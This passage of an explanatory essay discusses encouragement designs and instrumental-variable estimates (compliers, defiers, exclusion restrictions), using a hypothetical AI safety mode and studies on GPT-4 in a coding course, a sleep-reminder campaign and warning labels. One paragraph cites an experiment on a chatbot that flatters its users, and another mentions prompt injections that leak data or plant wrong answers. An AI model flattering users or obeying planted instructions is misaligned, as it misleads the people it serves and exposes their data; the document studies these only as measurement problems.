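An increase in incidents after a prompt is not evidence of defiance, because a prompt can make outcomes worse without creating any defiers. For example, compliers might take more risks because they have the mode on. A prompt can also create many defiers and leave outcomes no worse, if the users it discourages would have gained nothing from the mode.

Turning users away can even be the right result. In de Paula and Tamer's model, clearer information reduces incidents if the people who favor the mode are the ones it protects. If a journalist wrongly believes that nobody would target her, a clearer prompt makes her more likely to leave the mode off, and her risk rises. A colleague who understands the danger but needs live browsing for work also faces more risk with the mode off, but leaving it off may still be the better choice for him.

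The most direct evidence of defiance is a fall in uptake within a group that the company defined before sending the prompt, like the fall from 55% to 51% among high-risk users in an earlier example. With only 1,000 such users in each half, chance could easily explain a fall that large.

### A test based on outcomes

If no recorded trait separates defiers from compliers, the company can look for impossible numbers in its outcome data. Balke and Pearl proposed the first such test in 1997, according to Miranda's *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026). Kitagawa (2015), Huber and Mellace (2015) and Mourifié and Wan (2017) refined it.

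The test uses the same subtraction that recovered the compliers' incident rates earlier. If there are no defiers, if the offer affects outcomes only through uptake, and if the offered and unoffered halves are equal in size, then subtracting the unoffered users with the mode on from the offered users with it on leaves the compliers. The test does this separately for users with and without an incident, and under these assumptions neither result can be negative. For users with the mode off, it subtracts the offered users from the unoffered ones.

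In the safer-mode example with defiers, 20% of users are compliers and 5% are defiers. The mode lowers the defiers' incident rate from 20% to 10%, and the data pass the test. Suppose instead that the mode lowers their rate from 40% to 30% and everything else stays the same.

| Uptake and outcome | Offered half | Unoffered half | Implied compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, incident | 2,400 | 2,700 | −300 |
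| On, no incident | 27,600 | 12,300 | 15,300 |
| Off, incident | 4,600 | 4,200 | −400 |
| Off, no incident | 65,400 | 80,800 | 15,400 |

Two of the implied numbers are negative, so at least one assumption must be false unless the negative values arose by chance. That is unlikely, because their standard errors are only about 70 and 95. In an experiment a tenth of the size, the numbers would be −30 and −40 with standard errors of about 23 and 30, and the company couldn't rule out chance.

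The test has more chances to find a problem when the outcome has more than two values. If the company records how much money each user loses, Kitagawa's version checks every range of losses. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) reports that Huber and Mellace test a weaker set of assumptions, and it also mentions a method that uses random forests to search for violations.

### Why a pass proves little

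The test detected these defiers only because incidents are so common among them. There are four times as many compliers as defiers, so an implied number turns negative only if the defiers' incident rate is more than four times the compliers' rate. Compliers have a rate of 6% with the mode on, so the defiers' rate must exceed 24% with the mode on, and the threshold is 32% with it off. The defiers' rates of 10% and 20% in the original example are well below these thresholds.

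Yet the estimate is equally wrong in both versions, with a Wald ratio of +0.67 points. The error depends on how much the mode helps defiers, whereas the test result depends on how often they have incidents.

A better test of the same data would not solve this. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) notes that Kitagawa was the first to show that these comparisons are sharp, meaning that if the data pass all of them, some population that satisfies every assumption would fit the data exactly. A company can therefore use the test to reject the assumptions but not to confirm them.

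### Why a failure may not mean defiers

The same table could come from a population with no defiers, if the prompt affected incidents directly. Suppose that 15% of users are always-takers, 15% are compliers and 70% are never-takers. The prompt frightens always-takers into choosing better passwords, which lowers their incident rate from 18% to 12%. Never-takers read in the prompt that most people don't need the mode, so they become careless and their rate rises from 5% to about 6.6%. If compliers have a rate of 4% when offered the mode and 4.7% when not, every number in the table stays the same.

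Miranda shows how to tell some of these failures apart by separating comparisons that use only uptake from those that also use outcomes. For a setting that is either on or off, the uptake comparison checks that uptake is at least as high with the offer as without it. If the offer is random and uptake falls, there must be defiers, whatever else the prompt does. If only the outcome comparisons fail, the company learns that the two assumptions can't both be true, but not which one is false. This is the case in the table, where uptake rises from 15% to 30%.

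These tests also assume that the company knows whether the prompt should raise or lower uptake. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) considers a condition that allows either direction, as long as compliers and defiers don't both exist. This condition would suit a detailed prompt that might reduce uptake overall.

If the company is confident that the prompt affects incidents only through uptake, a failed test also gives a minimum share of defiers. In the table, the unoffered half has 300 more users with the mode on and an incident than the offered half. Always-takers can't account for the excess, because they have the same outcomes in both halves. At least 300 of the 100,000 users in each half, or 0.3%, must therefore be defiers. The same reasoning for users with the mode off raises the minimum to 0.4%. Kwon and Roth derived this kind of bound in 2024 by searching over all possible sets of outcomes,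 and Miranda obtains the same number from a single calculation. Since uptake caps the share at 15%, the company would know only that the true share, which is 5%, lies between 0.4% and 15%.

### Counting defiers in a single experiment

Christy and Kowalski try to estimate the number of defiers from uptake alone. They treat the people in the experiment as a fixed group rather than the usual sample from a much larger population, so the only thing left to chance is who gets the offer. They then look for the mix of types that would produce the observed counts under the largest number of possible assignments.

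The paper's opening example is a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor offers three of them a payment for quitting. Two of these three quit, and so does one of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose which three patients get the offer. Three mixes of types match the two quit rates.

| Always-takers | Compliers | Defiers | Never-takers | Assignments that produce the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
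| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

The last mix produces the data most often, so the best estimate is that the payment would get four patients to quit and would keep two others from quitting.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) uses a smaller example to show why the assignment carries any information about types. One of two users, chosen at random, gets an offer. If they are an always-taker and a never-taker, exactly one of them will have the setting on, whoever gets the offer. If they are a complier and a defier, either both will have it on or neither will. Average uptake is the same in both cases, but the number of users with the setting on depends on the assignment only in the second.

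Christy and Kowalski apply their method to two published experiments. In the first, Tappin and colleagues (2015) offered 306 pregnant smokers payment for quitting and gave another 306 the usual care. Of those offered payment, 23% quit, compared with 8% of the others. Christy and Kowalski estimate that there were no defiers, but their 95% credible set, which treats every mix of types as equally likely at the start, runs from 0% to 12%.

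The second is the organ donation experiment, where an estimated 21 of the 115 respondents (18%) were defiers, with a credible set from 0% to 30%. Christy and Kowalski calculate that 3.4% of all possible assignments would produce the data if there were 21 defiers, and 3.1% if there were none. This is only slight evidence for defiers, as they acknowledge in their summary: "Evidence is weak, but it exists".

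Chen and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough to use. They study tests for whether an experiment includes both compliers and defiers, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Averaged over populations similar to any given one, such a test detects the two types at most 12.6% of the time, however large the experiment. With 100 people, including at least five compliers and five defiers, the limit is 5.06%, barely above the false alarm rate. A test can do better against one exact mix of types. With 30 people, the best test for a mix of 18 defiers and 12 compliers has a 31% chance of detecting it, but no chance of detecting a mix of 17 defiers and 13 compliers.

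They also show that in large experiments, the estimated share of defiers depends only on the two uptake rates. If both rates are above 50% or both are below it, the estimate tends to zero. If they are on opposite sides of 50%, it tends to the largest share those rates allow. Christy and Kowalski give an example. If 36% of the smokers had quit without payment and 50.3% with it, the effect would still have been 14 points, but the estimated share of defiers would have been 36% instead of zero.

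For the safer mode, where uptake is 15% without the offer and 30% with it, the method would estimate that there are no defiers, although 5% of users are defiers. If a new default raised uptake from 40% to 70%, the method would estimate that 30% of users are defiers, even if there were none.

Christy and Kowalski reply that their rule is meant to help someone who has to decide, not to serve as a test, and that weak evidence is better than none. In an experiment with 200 people, their rule does 1.56 times as well as assuming monotonicity if every mix of types is equally likely beforehand and only an exactly correct answer counts. Chen and colleagues instead judge estimates by their worst case. In large experiments, the worst-case squared error of the estimated defier share is at least four times that of always guessing 25%.

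Chen and colleagues also construct priors under which no data would change a person's belief about whether monotonicity holds. Christy and Kowalski respond that such priors are extremely rare and rule out many mixes of types in advance.

When a company has 200,000 users in its experiment, the 50% rule largely determines the estimate, so the critics have the stronger case. The company probably also wants to know how future users will respond. Christy and Kowalski agree that if the users in the experiment are a random sample from a very large population, uptake data can only establish the usual limits on the share of defiers in that population.

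### Prompting the same users more than once

De Paula and Tamer also work out what a company could learn by randomizing the prompt again for the same users. In their model, r is how much the prompt changes a user's chance of having the mode on. If the prompt makes no user less likely to have the mode on, r is between 0 and 1 for everyone, so r² is never larger than r. The average of r² therefore can't exceed the average of r, which is the first stage.

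Suppose the company randomizes the prompt separately in each of two months. It can calculate the average of r² from the shares of users who have the mode on in both months:

Average of r² = share among users prompted twice − 2 × share among users prompted once + share among users never prompted

In the safer-mode example with defiers, users have fixed responses. If they make a fresh choice each month, the three shares are 30%, 10% and 15%. The average of r² is then 30 − 20 + 15 = 25%, which is more than the first stage of 15%, so the prompt must put some users off. With fixed responses, the company can also calculate the share of defiers. The shares of compliers and defiers add up to 25% and differ by 15%, so 5% of users are defiers.

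The comparison can miss weaker discouragement. The detailed prompt described earlier raised uptake from 50% to 80% among the 20% of users who were worried about attacks, and lowered it from 10% to 5% among the rest. The averages of r and r² are both exactly 2%, so the comparison doesn't reveal that the prompt discourages most users. A third month would help, because if r were never negative, equal averages would mean that r was 0 or 1 for every user. The average of r³ would then also be 2%, but it is about 0.5%.

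With many more months of data, the company could estimate each user's chance of uptake with and without the prompt, then report separate effects of the mode for users the prompt encourages and users it discourages, instead of a single ratio that mixes them. A few months are not enough to classify individuals, because a worried user with an 80% chance of uptake with the prompt and a 50% chance without it will look like a defier 10% of the time.

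All of this requires that users' choices each month don't depend on their earlier choices or prompts, but most settings stay on until someone turns them off. Suppose that 10% of users are always-takers, 20% are compliers and none are defiers, and that compliers who turn the mode on leave it on. The mode is then on in both months for 30% of users prompted only in the first month and 10% of those prompted only in the second. Using the first group for the middle term of the formula gives an average r² of −20%, which is impossible, while using the second gives 20%.

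A company can check for this problem by comparing the two groups. If the model is right, the order of the months shouldn't matter, so the groups should have the same share of users with the mode on both times. De Paula and Tamer caution that a difference wouldn't show whether the cause was habit, a lasting effect of the first prompt or a change in users' preferences. The method is better suited to a setting that users choose separately for each chat, though one choice may still influence the next.

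## Does the offer act only through uptake?

A company can rule out defiers by locking a setting for everyone without an offer, but its estimate of the complier effect can still be wrong. Using the Wald ratio assumes that the whole difference in outcomes between the offered and unoffered halves comes from the setting. If the offer itself also changes what people do, the estimate includes that change, and low uptake magnifies the error.

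Sawada (2019), in *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions*, gives the size of the error for one-sided noncompliance. Let u be the share of offered users who turn the setting on. Then

Wald ratio = total effect on users who turn it on + direct effect on users who don't × (1 − u) / u

The total effect of the offer includes any direct effect on people who don't use the setting, as well as the effect of the setting itself. At 50% uptake, the direct effect on non-users is added to the estimate at its actual size, but at 10% uptake the formula multiplies it by nine. Sawada reanalyzed an experiment that brought microcredit to randomly chosen villages in Morocco, where new lending could affect wages and competition even for people who didn't borrow. The standard estimate for borrowers was 2.2 times the estimate that allowed for effects on non-borrowers, although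 chance could explain the gap.

Always-takers can respond to an offer too. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000) examined this in the flu-letter experiment in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*. Under the exclusion restriction, they estimated that vaccination lowered compliers' hospitalization rate by 8.2 percentage points. When they allowed the letter to affect always-takers directly, for instance by prompting doctors to vaccinate them earlier, the estimate for compliers fell to 3.7 points, and the letter seemed to lower always-takers' rate by 5.3 points. Both of these estimates are imprecise and depend on the statistical model, but they leave open the possibility that much of the letter's benefit did not come from extra vaccinations.

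### An announcement that lowered exam participation

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment that offered GPT-4 to a random 3,581 of the 5,831 active students in Code in Place, a free online programming course. These students got an email and a new button on their course page. The other 2,250 got neither and could not use the course's version of GPT-4, so there were no defiers. All students could later take an optional exam.

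| Group | Students | Took the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Not offered GPT-4 | 2,250 | 48.4% |
| Offered GPT-4 | 3,581 | 44.1% |
| Offered and used it | 510 | 62.4% |
| Offered and didn't use it | 3,071 | 41.1% |

The offer lowered exam participation by 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). It also lowered homework completion in the sixth week by 4.6 points. The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer.

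Nie and colleagues present these as effects of the announcement and don't divide them by uptake. Only 14.2% of offered students used the tool, so under the exclusion restriction the effect on users would be −4.3 / 0.142, or about −30 percentage points. Since 62.4% of users took the exam, about 93% of them would have taken it without GPT-4. That is hard to believe when the rate in the control group was 48%. Before the offer, users had attended slightly more class sections than non-users (an average of 1.75 out of two, compared with 1.64), but their application and coding scores were almost the same. The outcome tests described earlier would still not reject the assumptions, because 93% is a possible rate.

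Suppose instead that using GPT-4 had no effect on whether students took the exam. Non-users would then need a participation rate of 46.1% without the announcement for the control group's average to be 48.4%. The announcement would have lowered their rate by 5 points, to 41.1%. At 14.2% uptake, Sawada's formula multiplies a direct effect by six, which turns these 5 points into the implausible 30. A small discouraging effect on many students is much more likely than a huge one on the few who used the tool, especially since 77.6% of students who received the offer opened the email.

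It is less clear why the news discouraged students. Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made some worry about programming jobs or compare themselves unfavorably with AI, and that others may distrust AI in teaching. The drop was largest among students aged 23 to 40, which fits the first explanation. However, offered students who had enrolled to get a programming job were only 1.3 points less likely to take the exam than other offered students. Some students may also have left to learn from the public ChatGPT, but in a survey of the same course only 2% reported using it. The email contained no warnings, and only about 15% of offered students clicked through to the tool's opening page, which did.

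In countries that rank low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, the offer seemed to have the opposite effect. Participation was 42.3% with the offer and 27.5% without it, while 14.4% of offered students used the tool. Dividing the 14.8-point difference by the 14.4% uptake gives an increase of 103 percentage points among users. A yes-or-no outcome can't rise by more than 100 points, so an assumption may have failed, but with only 180 students from these countries, the result could also be due to chance.

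### Exam scores when some students skip the exam

Nie and colleagues estimate a complier effect on exam scores, where they consider the exclusion restriction reasonable because they expect the announcement to have little effect on performance. Among students who took the exam, those with the offer averaged 87.0 out of 100 and those without it 86.1. The complier estimate is a gain of 4.5 points (90% confidence interval −0.3 to 9.7). When they use a statistical model to fill in scores for students who skipped the exam, the estimate rises to 6.9 points (0.3 to 14.1).

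But the announcement also changed who took the exam, so the exam-takers in the two groups are no longer comparable. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) mentions the same problem with final test scores, which exist only for students who don't drop out. If the offer only ever discouraged people from taking the exam, about 9% of the control group's exam-takers (4.3 of 48.4 points) would have skipped it if offered GPT-4. If these students averaged 77, the rest averaged 87.0, the same as the offered group, and the gain disappears.

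*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) reviews a method from 2009 that gives a range for the average effect on people whose outcome would be observed with or without the treatment. Here, the analyst would remove the highest 9% of the control group's scores to get the upper end of the range, and the lowest 9% to get the lower end. Because no score exceeds 100, the offer could have raised the average by at most about 2.3 points. If the lowest 9% of scores averaged 40, the lower end would be a loss of 3.6 points. The method also assumes that the offer moves everyone's exam-taking in the same direction. This is monotonicity applied to taking the exam instead of using the tool. The higher participation in less developed countries casts some doubt on this assumption.

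Filling in the missing scores doesn't solve the problem. The model Nie and colleagues used had a typical error of about 19 points, roughly as large as the spread of the scores, so its predictions were little better than using the average score for every student. It was also fitted only to students who took the exam. If missed exams count as zero, the offered group's average falls below the control group's, 38.4 against 41.7, but Nie and colleagues rightly consider that comparison misleading.

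### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, its recommender system ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The extra ranking stopped once a user received one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 in the control group. The higher ranking is the offer, and seeing at least one reminder is the uptake. In the treatment group, 18.5% saw a reminder, against 2.3% in the control group, so the first stage was 16.2 percentage points.

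| Outcome during the campaign | Effect of the higher ranking (ITT) | Complier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| App use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total app use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The campaign increased the late-night use it was supposed to reduce. The standard errors assume that each user's eight days are independent, but the increases in the table would remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

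The complier estimate for late-night use can make the relative increase look too large, because it compares the extra use among compliers with an average over all users. About a third of users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and almost none of them can be compliers. Relative to the average for the other two thirds, the increase is about 60%. It would be even smaller if compliers use the app at night more than the average user in that group.

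Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender learning from users' reactions to the celebrity clips, which revealed interests it had underestimated, and changing their feeds accordingly. The share of recommendations devoted to games rose by about 4% of its usual level and stayed higher over the next eight weeks, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The clips could instead have acted as advertising for celebrity content. Recommendations shifted most toward categories popular with celebrity fans, but users' willingness to watch what they were shown rose more evenly across categories, which fits learning better than advertising.

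The exclusion restriction could hold despite this learning. If the recommender changes a user's feed only after that user sees a reminder, the higher ranking still acts only through uptake. The complier estimate is then the effect of a reminder together with all the recommender's responses to it, not of the message alone. So the same clip might reduce late-night use on a platform whose recommender didn't adjust to people's reactions to it.

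Other details cast more doubt on the assumption. The higher ranking may have caused a user who would have seen a reminder anyway, perhaps in the afternoon, to see it at 2 a.m. instead. Counting everyone who saw at least one reminder also treats a user who saw one clip the same as a user who saw ten, although someone who watches the first may receive more.

Luo and colleagues checked the users who never opened the app at night and found that the experiment changed neither their exposure to reminders nor their total use. This check rules out some mistakes in the set-up but not the problems above, because the higher ranking never applied to these users' feeds. The recommender also pools data across users, so reactions in the treatment group may have altered feeds in the control group. Luo and colleagues expect this to make their estimates too small, since both groups' feeds would shift in the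 same direction.

### Safety prompts as warnings

A prompt for a safety setting usually mentions a danger, and people may respond to that warning without turning the setting on. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, testing three banners above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the user was talking to an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw the system. The two banners that warned of flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their stated intention to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

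A safety prompt that made people use the product less would reduce security incidents even if the setting did nothing. In the original safer-mode example, without defiers, the mode lowers the compliers' monthly incident rate by 3 points, and the first stage is 20 points. Suppose the prompt's warning also lowers every user's rate by 0.3 points. The ITT changes from −0.6 to −0.9, and the Wald ratio from −3 to −4.5. A mode with no effect would appear to lower the compliers' rate by 1.5 points, or by 15 points if the prompt raised uptake by only 2 points.

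A researcher can sometimes avoid this by not mentioning the outcome in the offer. Duflo and Saez, in *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions*, paid employees $20 to attend a benefits fair and left the retirement plan out of the invitation. A company could invite users to try a new mode without describing any attacks. But users need to know about the attacks to decide whether the mode is worth its restrictions, so such an invitation protects the estimate by leaving them less informed.

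### Partial use and unrecorded incidents

The Copilot trial showed how reducing graded use to yes or no can make the exclusion restriction less plausible, a problem Miranda also describes. This can happen with a safety setting even if the prompt contains no warning. Suppose always-takers often switch the mode off for single chats, and a prompt persuades them to leave it on. They count as having the mode on either way, but their incident rate falls. If it falls from 14% to 12% in the safer-mode example, the ITT is −0.8 points and the Wald ratio is −4 instead of −3.

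A better measure of uptake is the share of a user's risky chats that they have with the mode on. The ratio then estimates a weighted average effect per unit of use. The company also has to check which activity the mode covers. According to OpenAI, Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, its coding agent, so a user who keeps the mode on all month could still have a leak in Codex.

The setting may also change which incidents the company finds out about. Suppose the company detects half of all incidents when the safer mode is off and 80% when it is on, because the mode keeps better records or its users report more. If the mode lowers the compliers' true incident rate from 8% to 5%, their recorded rate is 4% either way, and the estimated effect is zero. Parental controls are a more extreme case because only linked accounts can send a parent an alert. Counting alerts would make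 linking look harmful even if it changed nothing about teenagers' distress.

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode doesn't by itself change which records business customers can review through its compliance service. A company that relied on those records would avoid one source of bias but would still have to decide what to count. The mode limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't remove malicious instructions from web pages or files. A count of leaks would therefore miss an instruction that only made ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

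### Colleagues and families

The retirement-plan experiment shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when people talk to each other. Duflo and Saez randomly chose two thirds of a university's 330 departments, then sent the $20 invitation to a random half of those departments' employees who had not joined the plan.

| Employees not yet in the plan | Attended the fair | Joined the plan within 4.5 months |
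|---|---|---|
| Invited | 28.0% | 4.5% |
| Not invited, but with invited colleagues | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| In departments without invitations | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Colleagues without an invitation were three times as likely to attend as employees in departments where nobody got one. Dividing the difference in joining between invited employees and their colleagues by the difference in attendance gives about −6 points. This would suggest that the fair put people off the plan, though the negative sign could be due to chance. But the comparison between departments shows that the invitations raised enrollment. Colleagues may have passed on what they learned, or people who came with a colleague may have been more receptive than people who came for the money. The payment may also have made the fair seem less worthwhile. We can't tell these explanations apart from this experiment.

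A company whose customers share workspaces could copy this design by randomly choosing workspaces, then users within them. Comparing all users in chosen and unchosen workspaces gives the overall effect of the prompts, and comparing only the uninvited users measures the spillover. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) recommends making each offer private and personal, so that one person's offer doesn't influence another's uptake. Private offers are easy to make inside an app, but they don't stop one user's protection from benefiting others.

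Family members are harder to treat as separate units because they may decide with each other in mind. In an experiment in Kenya, researchers waived most bank fees for randomly chosen spouses. About two thirds of those with an offer opened an account and no spouse without one did, so noncompliance was one-sided. But one spouse's account could still affect the other's business or decision to open an account. *Sharp bounds for within-household encouragement designs with interference* (Acerenza, Martinez-Iriarte and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates ranges instead of a complier effect. It proves that assuming spouses ignore each other's choices doesn't by itself narrow the range for the effect of assigning accounts directly. The assumption can narrow the range for the effect of one spouse's offer on the other spouse. For parental controls, randomizing whole families avoids some of this interference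 if the company counts a linked pair of accounts as a single case of uptake.

### Separating the warning from the setting

A company can find out how much of the effect comes from the warning by adding a group that gets the warning without the invitation to turn on the mode. In the safer-mode example, if the warning lowers everyone's incident rate by 0.3 points, the results would be as follows.

| Group | Uptake | Incident rate |
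|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 5.6% |
| Warning only | 10% | 5.3% |
| Warning and invitation to turn on the mode | 30% | 4.7% |

Comparing the last two groups gives (4.7 − 5.3) / 0.20, or −3 points, which is the true complier effect, whereas comparing the third group with the first gives −4.5. The second group also shows the effect of the warning alone, which may be all the company needs if the mode is a nuisance. With the same number of users in each group, this design requires 50% more users than one with two groups.

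This works only if the warning has the same direct effect with and without the invitation. Users who read that a protective mode exists may feel safer and become less careful, whether or not they turn it on. The warning alone may also lead some users to look for the mode. If it raised uptake to 14%, the first stage would be 16 points, and the compliers would be users who turn the mode on after the invitation but not after the warning alone. Defiers are also possible, because a user might turn the mode on after the warning alone but reject it after reading about its restrictions in the invitation. Telling people about a danger without mentioning the protection is also ethically difficult, though the company could send them the invitation a month later.

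Duflo and Saez had some evidence of this kind. A follow-up questionnaire asked employees detailed questions about their savings and the retirement plan, and it had no effect on enrollment. They reasoned that an invitation that never mentioned the plan was even less likely to have a direct effect.

A company can also test the prompt on people who can't act on it. Members of managed workspaces, for example, can't turn on Lockdown Mode themselves, so if the company prompts a random half of them, any difference in incidents between the halves should come almost entirely from the prompt itself. These members may react to the prompt differently from people with personal accounts, so finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive.

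When there is no extra group, Sawada's method uses a measure taken before the experiment, such as a detailed risk score, to estimate the offer's direct effect on non-users. If people who decline the setting mostly had scores between the 30th and 60th percentiles, the method assumes that their outcomes without the offer would mostly have fallen between the same percentiles of the control group's outcomes. The direct effect is the difference between their actual outcomes and these assumed ones. The measure must rank people in roughly the same order as the outcome would, and a risk score may not do this when incidents are rare.

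To solve the recording problem, the company needs an outcome that it measures in the same way whether the mode is on or off. It could survey every user in the experiment, or plant the same harmless test instruction in material they all receive and count how often dummy data reaches a server it controls. This test would measure how well the mode blocks leaks, but not any change in how often users expose themselves to real attacks, so the company would still need the survey or another independent count of real incidents.

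## Experimental designs that would settle the disagreement

Even with a fair count of incidents and a separate group that receives only the warning, a company still wouldn't know whether its prompt discourages some users from turning the mode on, or what the mode does for users the prompt doesn't persuade. The four views differ mainly in how they handle these two gaps. A company can partly fill them by comparing two prompts, asking users what they want before assigning anything, prompting the same users repeatedly, or switching the mode on for users.

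### Comparing two prompts

Locking the mode excludes defiers, but it is hard to justify once everyone has access. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, proposes testing two offers that move compliers and defiers in opposite directions. The estimate, called the difference-in-instrumental-variables estimand, is

(ITT of prompt A − ITT of prompt B) / (First stage of prompt A − First stage of prompt B)

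Under the following conditions, the estimate is a weighted average of the mode's average effect on users prone to persuasion and its average effect on users prone to resist, with neither weight negative. Prompts A and B must be assigned at random and affect outcomes only through uptake of the mode. Prompt A must persuade at least as many users as prompt B and put off no more, and the prompts must differ in at least one of these numbers. The mode's average effect on each group must also be the same under either prompt.

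Suppose prompt A is the earlier prompt for which the estimate had the wrong sign, with 20% compliers and 5% defiers. Prompt B has the same text but sends users to the settings menu instead of giving them a button. As before, the mode lowers the incident rate by 2 points for compliers and 10 for defiers.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Defiers | 5% | 7% | −2 points |
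| First stage | 15 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| ITT | +0.10 points | +0.42 points | −0.32 points |
| ITT / first stage | +0.67 points | +6 points | −4 points |

Each prompt on its own makes the mode look harmful. The contrast gives an estimate of −4 points, which is the average effect on the 6% of users whom only A persuades and the 2% whom only B discourages.

If both prompts share one unprompted group, that group cancels out of the formula, leaving an ordinary Wald ratio with prompt B in place of no prompt. Monotonicity then has to hold only between the two prompts. The company still can't observe whether it does, but it can choose prompts that make it likely, such as a button and a menu, since few people who would turn the mode on through a menu would refuse to do it with a button.

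The estimate of −4 is imprecise. With 100,000 users per prompt, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to −1. It also leaves out anyone who responds to both prompts in the same way. Comparing the earlier reminder with the detailed prompt would give −1 point, which is the correct effect for users who aren't worried about attacks, but it wouldn't measure the effect for worried users.

One of Caro-Burnett's applications uses data on 17,309 Colombian students. Some offers paid students for attending secondary school, and another added $300 for enrolling in higher education. Enrolling is the uptake and graduating is the outcome. The estimated effect was 0.36 (standard error 0.34) using the $300 offer alone and 0.75 (standard error 0.12) using the contrast. The second estimate would mean that three quarters of the students who enrolled because of the offers graduated.

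The two samples used to test the offers had enrollment rates of 18% and 24% without an offer. The $300 offer raised enrollment by 3 points within its own sample but by 7 points in the combined data used for the estimate. Differences between the samples therefore probably explain some of the contrast. A company can avoid this problem by randomizing both prompts among the same users.

### Asking users what they want first

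Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, proposes asking people for their preferred option before assigning one. For the safer mode, the steps would be:

1. Describe the mode to every user and ask whether they want it on or off.
2. Assign on or off at random, with a somewhat higher chance of the option the user asked for, such as 60%.
3. Let users who reject their assignment go back to the option they asked for.

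Among users who asked for the mode, everyone assigned to it should then have it on, so only those assigned to "off" can depart from their assignment. Among users who asked for "off", only those assigned to the mode can depart. Noncompliance is therefore one-sided in each group, and a separate Wald ratio for each gives the effect on users who would accept the option they didn't ask for. The table shows invented results.

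| Asked for | Share of users | Incident rate, assigned on | Incident rate, assigned off | Accept the other option | Effect of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 30% | 9% | 11% | 40% | −5 points |
| Off | 70% | 4% | 4.5% | 50% | −1 point |

For users who asked for the mode, the estimated effect is (9 − 11) / 0.40 = −5. Together the two estimates cover 47% of users, including some who would be always-takers or never-takers in an experiment with a prompt.

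The design also makes it easier to inform users without distorting the estimated effect. An honest description can create defiers if only the offered half reads it. In this design, everyone reads it before the random assignment, so it affects both halves equally.

Kaji shows that if people care only about which option they end up with, any tilt toward the stated option makes it best for them to name their true favorite. Users would break the rule that people end up with either their assigned option or their stated one if they said "on" to appear responsible and later turned the mode off, or if they changed their mind after a blocked download. With only two options, the rule can fail only among users who were assigned what they asked for, so the company can count the failures. In a prompt experiment, the company can't count violations of monotonicity this way.

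Kaji developed the design for trials with three or more options, such as a standard mode, a safer mode and a stricter one. With that many options, an ordinary randomized trial can't identify the effect of one option relative to another for any fixed group of people, even under several strong versions of monotonicity together. A user who rejects the safer mode might move to either of the others, so the data can't isolate the same group under two options. Asking users for their favorite solves this by fixing where each one goes after rejecting an assignment. The company can't reliably learn their second choices this way, because people who can switch to their favorite may not care how they rank the rest.

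The company has to switch the mode on for some users who have just declined it, although those users can switch it off again. The results apply to people who had to think about the mode, so they don't show how an ordinary prompt would perform. Users' preferences must also stay the same for the whole month, which Kaji considers plausible only when the question and the treatment are close in time.

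### Offering and withdrawing the prompt

Prompting the same users in some months and not in others is the most direct way to find out whether a prompt makes some people leave the mode off. If responses are fixed, the company can learn each user's type from one month with the prompt and one without. In the example with defiers, 20% of users would have the mode on only in the prompted month and 5% only in the unprompted month. Comparing each group's incidents in the two months would give effects of −2 and −10 points, whereas the single experiment gave +0.67. With 200,000 users, the margins of error would be about 0.4 and 1 point. Randomizing which month comes first would keep a general rise in attacks from biasing the comparison.

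To check whether responses are fixed, the company can count the users whose uptake changes between two months with the same assignment. If responses vary, it needs many more months. De Paula and Tamer suggest in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* that it may be quicker to ask people how likely they are to choose the treatment in each situation. A short series of real choices could then show whether the stated chances are accurate.

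Repeating the experiment also narrows the range for the ATE. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width is at most the share of users who never have the mode on plus the share who always do. With fixed responses, that is 75 points in the example, compared with 85 from a single experiment. More months wouldn't narrow the range further, because always-takers and never-takers never change. If every user sometimes had the mode on and sometimes off, the width would shrink toward zero.

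These results require users to make a fresh choice each month, so the company would have to switch the mode off for everyone at the start of the month. Always-takers would be unprotected until they turned it back on, and a notice about the reset would itself be a prompt.

### Switching the mode on for a random group

None of these designs can estimate the mode's effect on users who firmly refuse it. To measure that effect, the company has to switch the mode on for them and not let them switch it off.

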